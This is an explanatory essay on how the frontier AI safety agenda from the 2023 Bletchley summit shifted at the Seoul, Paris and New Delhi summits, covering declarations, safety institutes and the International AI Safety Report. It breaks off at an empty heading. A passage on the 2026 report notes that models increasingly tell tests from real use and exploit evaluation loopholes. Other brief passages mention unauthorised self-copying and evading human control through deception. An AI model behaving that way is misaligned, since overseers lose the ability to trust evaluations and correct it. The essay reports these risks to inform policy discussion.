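# How the Frontier AI Safety Agenda Set at Bletchley Shifted at Later Summits

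## How Bletchley put frontier AI risk on the international agenda

The AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, was the first international summit on the dangers of the most capable AI models. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, convened it, and about 150 people from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society attended. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed its main text, the Bletchley Declaration. Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and the subject changed over the course of these summits. The British and American governments also removed "safety" from the names of the institutes they had set up to test AI models. In late 2026, Britain put human control of AI back at the top of its diplomatic agenda.

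A framing is the choice of which problem talks should address, and it determines which facts, people and remedies count as relevant. For example, talks about AI-designed pathogens need biologists and tests of what models can do, while talks about biased hiring software need employment lawyers and audits. A first-mover framing gains influence because the people who chose it convened the first talks on the subject. An agenda is the list of matters that governments discuss and act on together, and their actions can differ from what they say about those matters. A summit declaration is a statement that governments endorse but that does not legally bind them. A government can therefore sign a text about catastrophic risk and do nothing further, or drop the word "safety" from its speeches and keep testing models for the same dangers.

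### What governments had already agreed

Diplomats were already working on AI before the Bletchley summit in 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, describes Britain's part in the principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, issued in May 2019, which called for AI to be inclusive, human-centred, fair, transparent, safe and accountable. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, had a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI that applied more widely than any other text. The Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. As host, the UK Government acknowledged all of this work in its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

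Two efforts focused more closely on the most capable models. Under Japan's presidency, the G7's Hiroshima Process produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, published in the same week as the Bletchley summit. The European Parliament had added general-purpose AI systems to the draft EU AI Act in June 2023. Lawmakers later added a stricter category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which initially covered models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and passed the Act in March 2024.

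Bletchley gave governments a forum solely for the most capable models, with participants from inside and outside the existing international groups. The G7 code, by contrast, came from seven rich democracies, and the EU's law covers one market. Michael Frank's analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, lists nine participating countries that belonged to none of the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates.

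### How Britain chose the subject

In 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested holding a summit on the ethical use of AI in London by the end of 2019. The committee thought the technology's real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. When Sunak revived the idea of a British summit in 2023, he focused it instead on the risks of frontier AI.

Ritchie and colleagues describe how the summit came about. In March 2023 Sunak's ministers were still calling it premature to regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. In May the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Sunak, discussed existential risk and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. All three also signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which the Center for AI Safety released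 on 30 May. Sunak announced the summit in June. He also refocused a £100 million taskforce on foundation models towards safety and appointed a new head, the investor Ian Hogarth, who had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

This helps explain why the word "frontier" met with suspicion, though it does not prove that the companies wrote the agenda. The term spread in 2023 through a debate about regulation, where Markus Anderljung and others used it for models whose dangerous capabilities could pose severe risks to public safety. They reasoned that the most capable models need vast and fast-growing amounts of computing power, so only a few firms can build them, and a government could regulate those firms and leave everyone else alone. In July 2023 four of these firms, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, founded an industry body called the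 Frontier Model Forum. Anderljung also helped write the 2025 history, which calls the concept of frontier AI useful.

The Forum's members defined frontier models as ones that "exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that this was a moving target and left every model already on the market outside regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. For the summit, Britain defined frontier AI more broadly, as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced existing ones. This included the best models of 2023 and so partly answered Strait's objection. The definition is still a moving target, because a model can drop out of it when better ones appear, however dangerous it remains.

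The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, defined AI safety very broadly as preventing and reducing harms from AI, whether physical, psychological or economic, to anyone from an individual to the whole world. But it limited the summit to two dangers, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is deliberate harmful use of an AI system, for instance to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. According to the introduction, misinformation, discrimination and mass automation also mattered, but existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle them. This division of labour is defensible, but it also meant that the national leaders and chief executives at Bletchley would spend most of their time on the problems Britain had picked.

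The UK Government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, covered a wider range of risks than the summit's agenda. The paper, which carried a disclaimer saying it was not official policy, discussed damage to the information environment, disruption of labour markets and bias before misuse and loss of control. It gave two reasons for government involvement. First, developers specify a learning process that produces hundreds of billions of numbers nobody can read, so they can only test how a model behaves, and no set of tests covers every situation. Second, competition makes this problem worse, because a firm racing to release a model bears only part of any harm the model does and so has too little reason to invest in safety.

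The paper acknowledged that it had little evidence of present danger, so the argument for acting in 2023 rested on where AI capabilities were heading. It described the effect of current systems on biological and chemical risks as limited, and noted that studies had not yet compared the help a model gives with what a web search already offers. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, often got stuck in loops.

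In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) made that argument to the public on 26 October, the day the paper came out. He said that in the "most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, though people did not need to worry about this yet and some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that leaders still had a duty to act because the consequences would be grave and many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning. The action he proposed was to learn more. Britain would "not rush to regulate", since it could hardly write sensible laws for something it did not understand, and would build a public institute to test models instead of relying on companies to assess their own.

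The planned guest list had only about 100 people, so most of the civil society groups in town for the summit met at the British Library, where they complained that the agenda was too narrow. The hardest choice was whether to invite China. Some Conservative MPs were opposed, while Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean much less, and nobody was sure that China would accept. Sunak defended the invitation by arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power.

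Inviting China also affected what the summit discussed, because a candid session on state espionage would have been difficult to hold with China present. British officials had written of misuse by "non-state actors", and Frank noticed that the talk about cybersecurity at Bletchley also kept to such actors, although much of the worry in Washington about AI and hacking concerned China itself.

### What the United States did the same week

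The United States backed the summit and, in the same week, set out a broader view of the problem in Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), has eight guiding principles. Safety and security come first, followed by innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad.

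On the most capable models, Biden went further than Sunak. He directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defence, to make companies report on what the order calls dual-use foundation models. These are models with at least tens of billions of parameters (adjustable numbers) that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden's examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Until the department set its own technical criteria, the requirement applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Companies had to report their training plans, how they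 protected the finished model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a system to find its flaws.

According to Ritchie and colleagues, the reporting duty covered only systems more advanced than any that existed at the time. It was still an obligation, whereas Britain had only promises from companies. But it was also easy to undo, and the White House rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (NIST, *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*), the day Donald Trump returned to office.

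The United States differed openly with Britain on the first day of the summit, when Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the US embassy in London. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) agreed that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity and required global action. But she also described a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake images, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition, and asked whether those harms were not existential for the people concerned. She argued that governments had to address the "full spectrum of AI risk" to define AI safety.

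Britain's definition of safety already included harm to individuals, so the dispute was over the agenda. British officials wanted to leave bias and disinformation to other forums, while Harris wanted them discussed alongside bioweapons. Sunak also considered regulation premature, whereas Harris called the companies' voluntary commitments a first step and warned that, without strong oversight, some firms would put profit ahead of public safety. She hoped American domestic policies would "serve as a model for global policy", a rival bid for first-mover influence on the day Britain was making its own.

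### What the Declaration committed governments to

The text that governments endorsed on 1 November accommodates both positions without fully integrating them. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) begins with the benefits of AI for health, education, food and the climate. The signatories then turn to human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content, all of which they call "critically important". They do not mention frontier AI until the fourth paragraph.

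The Bletchley Declaration uses the British definition of frontier AI, general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the time. It adds specialised AI with capabilities that could cause harm, so a tool that only designs proteins could qualify. It traces the risks to "intentional misuse" and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means that a system pursues what people actually want from it. This wording is softer than "loss of control", the phrase in Britain's own summit papers, and much softer than the sentence about extinction that Sunak had quoted six days earlier. The areas of special concern are cybersecurity and biotechnology, along with risks that frontier systems might amplify, such as disinformation, which British officials had tried to leave to others.

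In the most quoted line of the Bletchley Declaration, governments warned of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia signed the declaration alongside the United States, and no earlier summit had produced a comparable statement. The wording also subtly preserved Britain's order of priorities. The governments affirmed the "urgency" of dealing with everyday harms, but described understanding and acting on frontier risks as "especially urgent".

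For future work they set a two-part agenda on frontier AI:

- **Shared understanding.** Governments would identify the safety risks that concern them all and build a scientific, evidence-based picture of them, and keep it current as capabilities grow.
- **National policies.** Each country would develop policies in proportion to the risks. These would include more transparency from developers, evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing, and expertise and research in the public sector.

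Both parts are loose. The signatories resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" and accepted that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and laws. They set no limit on what a model may do and created no body to check whether anyone followed through. They assigned developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. The only firm plan was to meet again in 2024, and the signatories called future meetings "AI Safety Summits".

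The range of signatories was part of Bletchley's achievement. The European signatories were Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the EU itself. Brazil, Canada, Chile and the United States signed from the Americas, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed from Africa. The other signatories were Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea. New Zealand joined in October 2024. Every country that hosted a later summit had signed, so none of them could claim that it had never accepted the first agenda.

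It is harder to judge how deeply they had accepted it. In the UK Government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), a press release from the first day, a spokesperson for the French presidency welcomed work on the risks that "certain" frontier models "could cause". The South Korean statement does not mention catastrophe and praises the country's strength in AI. Neither future host sounded much like Sunak on risk, though diplomats choose bland words for many reasons.

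### Testing, a scientific report and more summits

On the second day, a smaller group agreed a plan for testing models. In the chair's summary, Britain announced "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released". The details later in the summary are weaker. Countries would develop public testing capacity "depending on their circumstances", and companies would support independent evaluation of their next models. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) credited the deal to "like-minded governments and AI companies", a narrower group than the Declaration's signatories.

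The testing was to be done by a new kind of government body, the AI safety institute, which tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain opened the first, known as AISI, on 2 November by making Hogarth's taskforce permanent. The UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gave its mission as preventing "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI, and said it would examine models before and after release. No British law required companies to give it access, so they did so by agreement. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all sent supportive statements for the launch, and the German government wrote that it was "interestedly taking notice".

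The United States placed its institute within NIST, the federal standards agency. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023) describes evaluating the most advanced models as the institute's central work. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) adds guidance on watermarks for AI-generated content, algorithmic discrimination and privacy, in keeping with Harris's speech. British ministers had also promised that AISI would look at bias and misinformation, so the two institutes' stated jobs were more alike than the two speeches would suggest.

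The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Sunak took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gives governments a shared scientific account of global warming. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, agreed to chair the writing group, and participating countries would nominate advisers. The report matched the first half of the agenda more directly than anything else the summit produced.

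On 27 October, before the summit, seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, published their AI safety policies. These were forerunners of today's frontier safety frameworks, which are a company's published rules on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them.

South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to hold the next full meeting a year after Bletchley. Participants left the most demanding ideas for those meetings. Several wanted to make the voluntary commitments legally binding. Some suggested that governments should presume that a powerful model is dangerous until its developer proves it safe, or should test models early in training. Participants in the session on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, raised a possible pause in some frontier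 development. They agreed that the models of 2023 posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule one out for later models, according to the chairs' notes in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

### From Bletchley to late 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2023 | Sunak announces a British AI safety institute |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
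| 1–2 November 2023 | Summit at Bletchley Park; Britain and the United States launch their institutes |
| May 2024 | Summit in Seoul, with Britain as co-chair |
| 20 January 2025 | The White House rescinds Executive Order 14110 |
| February 2025 | Summit in Paris; Britain renames its institute the AI Security Institute and keeps the initials AISI |
| June 2025 | The United States renames its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
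| February 2026 | Summit in New Delhi |
| Late 2026 | Britain puts human control of AI back at the top of its diplomatic agenda |

This sequence can be read in at least four ways. One reading is that the Seoul summit moved the Bletchley agenda into institutions and company commitments that continue regardless of later hosts' priorities. A second is that Paris ended the safety agenda, and what survived under new names was something else. A third is that New Delhi corrected an agenda that had been too narrow from the start, by making room for diffusion (the spread of AI use across countries, firms and public services) and AI sovereignty (a country's ability to decide for itself how people build, run and use AI on its territory). A fourth is that the first framing never decided very much, because governments turn to dangerous capabilities when models start to show them, regardless of who called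 the first meeting.

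## First view: Seoul moved the agenda into institutions that outlast a summit

British ministers were making this argument before the Seoul summit had ended. In the UK Government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, from 21 May 2024, Sunak said that Britain had opened the first safety institute, that "numerous countries followed suit", and that a network of institutes would keep up the progress. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a UK Government press release from the summit's last day, 22 May, technology secretary Michelle Donelan spoke of a "Bletchley Effect" and announced "Phase Two" of the safety agenda, in which countries would take concrete steps and build the science that a shared approach needs.

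Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) give a fuller version of this view in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo from Oxford. Its sources are sympathetic to the summits: the memo's thirty named contributors include Yoshua Bengio, who chairs one of the products it praises, and organisers of earlier summits contributed at a workshop. They argue that the summits covered the most capable models, which no other forum did, and that governments met often enough for each summit to become a deadline for promises made at the last. They also say that safety teams inside AI companies gained influence, which is hard for an outsider to check, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models built on summit commitments.

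The argument for durability is that a summit host can choose the theme of a two-day meeting but cannot so easily redirect a laboratory in another country that has staff, a budget and a programme of tests, or a group of scientists with a report due next year. If that is right, later hosts' speeches are weak evidence about the fate of the Bletchley agenda. It matters more whether the organisations founded around that agenda still work on misuse and loss of control.

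### Two texts and three goals

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak chaired a virtual leaders' session on the first day, and Donelan and the South Korean science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, chaired a ministers' meeting on the second. According to the programme in the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the organisers called the leaders' session "Building on the AI Safety Summit: towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future" and planned to ask some participants how they were fulfilling their Bletchley commitments.

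Each day had its own texts and signatories, listed in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders agreed to the Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI, which has an annex on scientific cooperation. Only ten countries and the EU signed: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) described the declaration as largely reaffirming earlier promises, with the network of institutes as the new element.

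Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. Mexico and New Zealand signed, though they had not done so at Bletchley, while Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not sign this time. The ministers hoped to have proposals on where a frontier model's risks become severe before the Paris summit. This was a more specific task than any that governments had accepted at Bletchley.

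China's absence from the Seoul ministerial statement mattered most. Its representatives attended the ministers' meeting and joined the discussion of safety. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *President Yoon at Seoul AI Summit 2024* reports that they signed the statement, but China is not on the official list of signatories, and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) also reports that it did not join the agreement. One Chinese company, Zhipu, signed the safety commitments that 16 AI firms made in Seoul. The Chinese government had endorsed the Bletchley agenda but did not join the texts that turned it into a work programme.

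The two added goals, innovation and inclusivity, can look like the first dilution of the Bletchley agenda. Governments at Bletchley had promised more "AI Safety Summits", but six months later the meeting's title no longer included "safety", even though Britain was co-chair. Lee said that the countries had "established the goals of AI governance as safety, innovation and inclusion", making safety one of three goals. Ministers also discussed public services, energy-saving chips and start-ups' access to AI resources. Once governments had described the three goals as interrelated, a later host could stress innovation or inclusivity and still claim to be continuing the series.

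The new goals can also be read as a concession made to win wider support. Most of the 27 countries had no company building frontier models, so an agenda confined to controlling such models gave them little to do. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that people working on AI in India, for example, cared most about health, education and agriculture, though they accepted that safety mattered. It suggests that a mix of safety and benefits might appeal to more developing countries. In return for this mix, ministers in Seoul endorsed a statement that described loss of control, including models that copy themselves without permission, more bluntly than the Bletchley Declaration had.

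The second reading fits Seoul better. Safety gained a network and a schedule for work on risk thresholds, while innovation and inclusivity received mostly statements of support. But Seoul did set a precedent for adding other goals to safety. The distinction between Seoul and Paris is also less clear than Velasco and colleagues suggest. They say Seoul added the opportunities of advanced AI to the discussion of its risks, while Paris added other subjects altogether, but ministers in Seoul were already discussing copyright, digital literacy and retraining.

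### The network of safety institutes

The safety institutes are the best evidence that Britain's first move influenced other governments, because founding an agency requires more of a government than signing a declaration. Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions that had a safety institute or something close to one by the autumn of 2024. They call the British, American and Japanese institutes a "first wave", and none of the three has regulatory powers. They trace the design to Britain and judge that the preparations for Bletchley heavily influenced all three.

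Governments outside that group copied less closely. Singapore gave the job to a research centre it had funded in 2022. The EU had begun designing an AI governance institution in 2021, and its AI Office can regulate, so the AI Act shaped the office at least as much as Sunak did. France made its evaluation centre part of a policy that prioritised innovation. Budgets also varied, from £100 million until 2030 for the British institute to $10 million for 2024/25 for the American one.

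The ten countries and the EU expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network" in the annex to the declaration, the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They wrote that their cooperation "may include" sharing information about what models can do, monitoring incidents, and building tests and data sets together, so they were not committed to any of these steps. According to *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* by KEI, a Washington think tank on Korea, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo announced plans to gather the institutes in San Francisco later that year, and South Korea promised to found its own institute.

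The network began work in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Statement of Intent but took no seats of their own, while Kenya joined without having signed it. In their mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described a forum for technical experts with four priorities:

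- **Research** on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI.
- **Testing**, including joint exercises and shared results from national evaluations.
- **Guidance** on matters such as how to interpret a test.
- **Inclusion** of countries at all levels of development, by sharing information and tools with them.

The members attached "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" to every one of the four.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes had already led a joint test of a single foundation model, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes as a "proof-of-concept". They wanted to begin working out how institutes in different countries should test together. The same model can score differently in two laboratories because one gave it more computing time per question, wrote better prompts or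 marked the answers more strictly. Until the institutes agree on such details, no government can safely rely on another's result, and every country has to repeat the work.

The network's first money went to research on synthetic content, meaning text, images and sound made by AI. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet for the San Francisco meeting, announced more than $11 million for this work. In London, Harris had listed fake images among AI's harms, while Sunak's officials had wanted to leave misinformation to other forums. The members also issued a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced systems, which was closer to Bletchley's main concerns. But the network served a broader agenda than Sunak's from the day it opened, when the American administration that had backed Bletchley was still in office.

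By 2026 the members had dropped "safety" from the network's name, and they met again in Seoul, alongside a machine-learning conference. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members, including the United States, and introduces the network's first best-practice guidance. The guidance covers how independent evaluators should define a test's purpose, keep settings and scoring comparable, and draw out the full ability of a model that might otherwise underperform. The Canadian institute added a paper urging evaluators to publish as much as possible, but to withhold details that could help an attacker when tests cover cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards. The network plans to address AI agents next. The members kept working together and produced something useful, though their first guidance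 document came about two years after the Statement of Intent.

### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report promised at Bletchley involved more countries than the network did. Bengio's team published an interim edition in May 2024, in time for Seoul, where ministers looked forward to the full version before the Paris summit. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the full version, appeared in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts.

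Governments, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations each nominate one person to an advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but the writers, led by Bengio, decide what goes into the report, and they recommend no policies. Nominating an expert therefore doesn't mean endorsing the findings. This arrangement keeps diplomats from bargaining over the science and makes it easier for governments to take part. The British institute and Mila, a Quebec research institute, supply the secretariat.

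In January 2025 the experts were divided on the dangers that Sunak had stressed. They broadly agreed that the AI of the time could not escape human control, but some thought this implausible in the next several years and others thought it likely. The evidence on weapons had grown. In experiments, an AI system sometimes produced better plans for making biological weapons than human experts with internet access did, and one company had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from low to medium. Real attempts still required substantial expertise and resources. The report also covered bias, privacy, copyright, the environment and the gap between countries that develop AI and those that do not, which made it much broader than the Bletchley agenda.

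The writers stopped work on the report on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced results from a new model, o3, that were strong enough for Bengio to add a note warning readers that AI had gained capabilities since the experts assessed the risks. A yearly report was evidently too slow, and the team began to publish updates between editions. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), published in November 2025, covers technical safeguards.

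The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. By then several developers had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Criminals and state-linked groups were using general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report still judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities that a loss of control would require. But models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, which is a problem for the institutes because testing is their main tool.

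Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the subject. They dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and quoted the Bletchley Declaration to explain the focus. They left broader concerns to other assessments, such as that of a new United Nations scientific panel, but kept labour markets and added a section on risks to human autonomy. This narrower scope is the most direct evidence for the first view. It was close to the division of labour that British officials had proposed in 2023, and they adopted it just as the summits were moving away from it.

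The politicians who introduced the edition had other priorities. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote about trust, adoption and prosperity. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister whose government was about to host the summit, said safety and security were critical but tied them to inclusion and fair access to computing power.

The United States no longer backs the report. In January 2025 its nominee to the panel was Saif Khan of the Commerce Department. A year later the United States was no longer on the panel, though the other 29 countries, including China, remained. The November update still counted 30 countries, which suggests that the United States left late in the process. Bengio confirmed that the Americans had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to support the final version. They gave no public reason. American researchers still helped write the report, and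 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers.

| Text or body | Date | Governments taking part | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
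| Network of institutes | November 2024 and 2026 | 9 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Advisory panel, first full report | January 2025 | 30 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Advisory panel, second report | February 2026 | 29 countries and the EU | No | Yes |

Bletchley's main diplomatic achievement was getting the United States and China to endorse the same text, but in 2026 neither the network nor the report had both countries. Velasco and colleagues anticipated part of this, warning that China might feel excluded and engage less if the summits relied heavily on the network.

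### Whether bodies without powers can last

The main objection to the first view is that these institutions depend on goodwill. No treaty underlies the network or the report. First-wave institutes cannot compel companies to hand over a model, the network cannot compel its members to share results, and the summits have no permanent secretariat to follow up on promises. Governments must decide again each year to pay the staff and let them cooperate. Britain, which has invested most in the arrangement, is poorly placed to hold it together. As Ritchie and colleagues point out, it lacks America's direct influence over the AI industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight.

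Velasco and colleagues concede much of this. They write that the summits depend heavily on what each host can organise and get from the others, that later hosts may know less about advanced AI than the first ones did, and that sustaining political will is harder than designing institutions. They propose a small core team that stays on from one summit to the next, joint planning by three successive hosts, and a separate track for advanced AI whose agenda the host could not set alone. These proposals suggest that they did not think Seoul had already secured the agenda.

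They reply that the arrangement worked partly because it was loose. Leaders joined quickly because joining bound them to little and each host could shape its own event, and rigid rules might have kept them away. The arrangement has also faced a hard test since the government of the United States, home to most of the leading developers, changed hands in January 2025 and turned against much of what its predecessor had done on AI. The report was still published without an American nominee, though on a narrower subject, and the network kept its American member under a new name. A treaty might have slowed these changes, but a government that has lost interest can also withhold resources from a treaty body.

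The reply is stronger for the report than for the network. The report is vulnerable because it relies on one sponsor. British officials provide much of its secretariat, and a British government that lost interest could do it serious damage. But its subject is plainly still the one set at Bletchley. The network's survival is less clear evidence that the agenda lasted. The British institute now presents the members' guidance as a way to promote "trusted adoption" and to help governments and businesses assess AI for "a wide spectrum of needs". A reliable method for comparing test scores works as well on a customer-service chatbot as on a model that might help someone make a pathogen, so the network could flourish for years while its members did little about either of the dangers Sunak had in mind.

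## Second view: Paris ended the safety agenda

The AI Action Summit met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and people with opposing views on AI policy agree that it broke with Bletchley. Some think governments gave up their only forum on the dangers of the most capable models. Others, led by US Vice President JD Vance, welcome the change because they think governments had been worrying about the wrong thing. Both camps can accept that the safety institutes and the scientific report survived, because their claim is about the priorities of national leaders and chief executives. These leaders met in 2023 to discuss misuse and loss of control, but in 2025 they talked mostly about investment, access and adoption. Scientists can keep measuring a danger after leaders lose interest in it, but it is then unclear who would act on their findings.

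### What France changed

French officials had been planning the change for months. In July 2024, the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024). Pouget reported that France had already lowered the priority of misuse and loss of control, and that it preferred to promote openness and innovation, partly to counter the British and American treatment of AI as a security matter. Pouget pointed to a report by France's government-appointed AI commission, which largely dismissed the risks as hype. The commission suggested that talk of danger helped justify rules that would keep newcomers out and leave the market to big American firms. Anne Bouverot, who co-chaired the commission, became President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit.

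France had its own newcomer, Mistral, to look after. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, pointed out that a former French digital minister is among the founders of Mistral, which builds large AI models.

The organisers in Seoul had already left "safety" out of their summit's title, and the French put "Action" in its place. Bouverot explained that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks", as quoted by Tech Policy Press. India co-chaired the Paris summit. According to the French organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, Indian officials sat on the steering committee and in all five working groups, and helped lead the one on global governance.

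The guest list also grew. About 150 people attended Bletchley, while CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* puts the number in Paris at more than 1,000, from over 100 countries. To justify the expansion, the organisers made the serious argument that only seven countries took part in all the main international AI initiatives, while 119 took part in none.

More than 700 people helped to prepare the summit, in five work tracks. Safety was part of one of them.

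| Track | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| Public interest AI | Shared data, open tools and training for countries and organisations that depend on a few large companies |
| Future of work | Effects on jobs, training, and talks between employers and workers |
| Innovation and culture | Faster adoption, computing infrastructure, copyright, reliable news |
| Trusted AI | Safety and security, cyberattacks, malicious use, manipulated information, ethics, discrimination |
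| Global governance | Coordination of overlapping international initiatives, and a place for countries outside them |

Misuse therefore stayed on the programme. The organisers of the Trusted AI track promised work on serious risks from malicious use, and the schedule included a half-day crisis exercise for AI developers and cybersecurity experts. Loss of control was not on the agenda. Transformer's *Leaked* reported that Bouverot saw "no evidence" for catastrophic risks and had called them "science fiction". The scientific report's experts took a similar view of loss of control in the AI of early 2025, but they were divided about the years ahead.

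Macron also used the summit to attract money. He announced investments of €109 billion in French AI and advertised the country's nuclear electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, followed with a €200 billion plan for Europe, of which companies and investors had pledged €150 billion. OpenAI executives told reporters that government leaders in private meetings cared more about building data centres than about safety, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

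The most durable French initiative may be Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI. Its backers want to fund shared resources such as open datasets and software, so that a hospital or a small country can use AI without depending entirely on a few companies. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital, quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, argued that institutions and money mattered far more than the summit's communiqué. Supporters of the Seoul summit make the same argument about the safety institutes. If an institution can sustain an agenda after the summits move to a new host, Current AI could do so for public-interest AI, a rival to the safety agenda.

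### Those who regret the change

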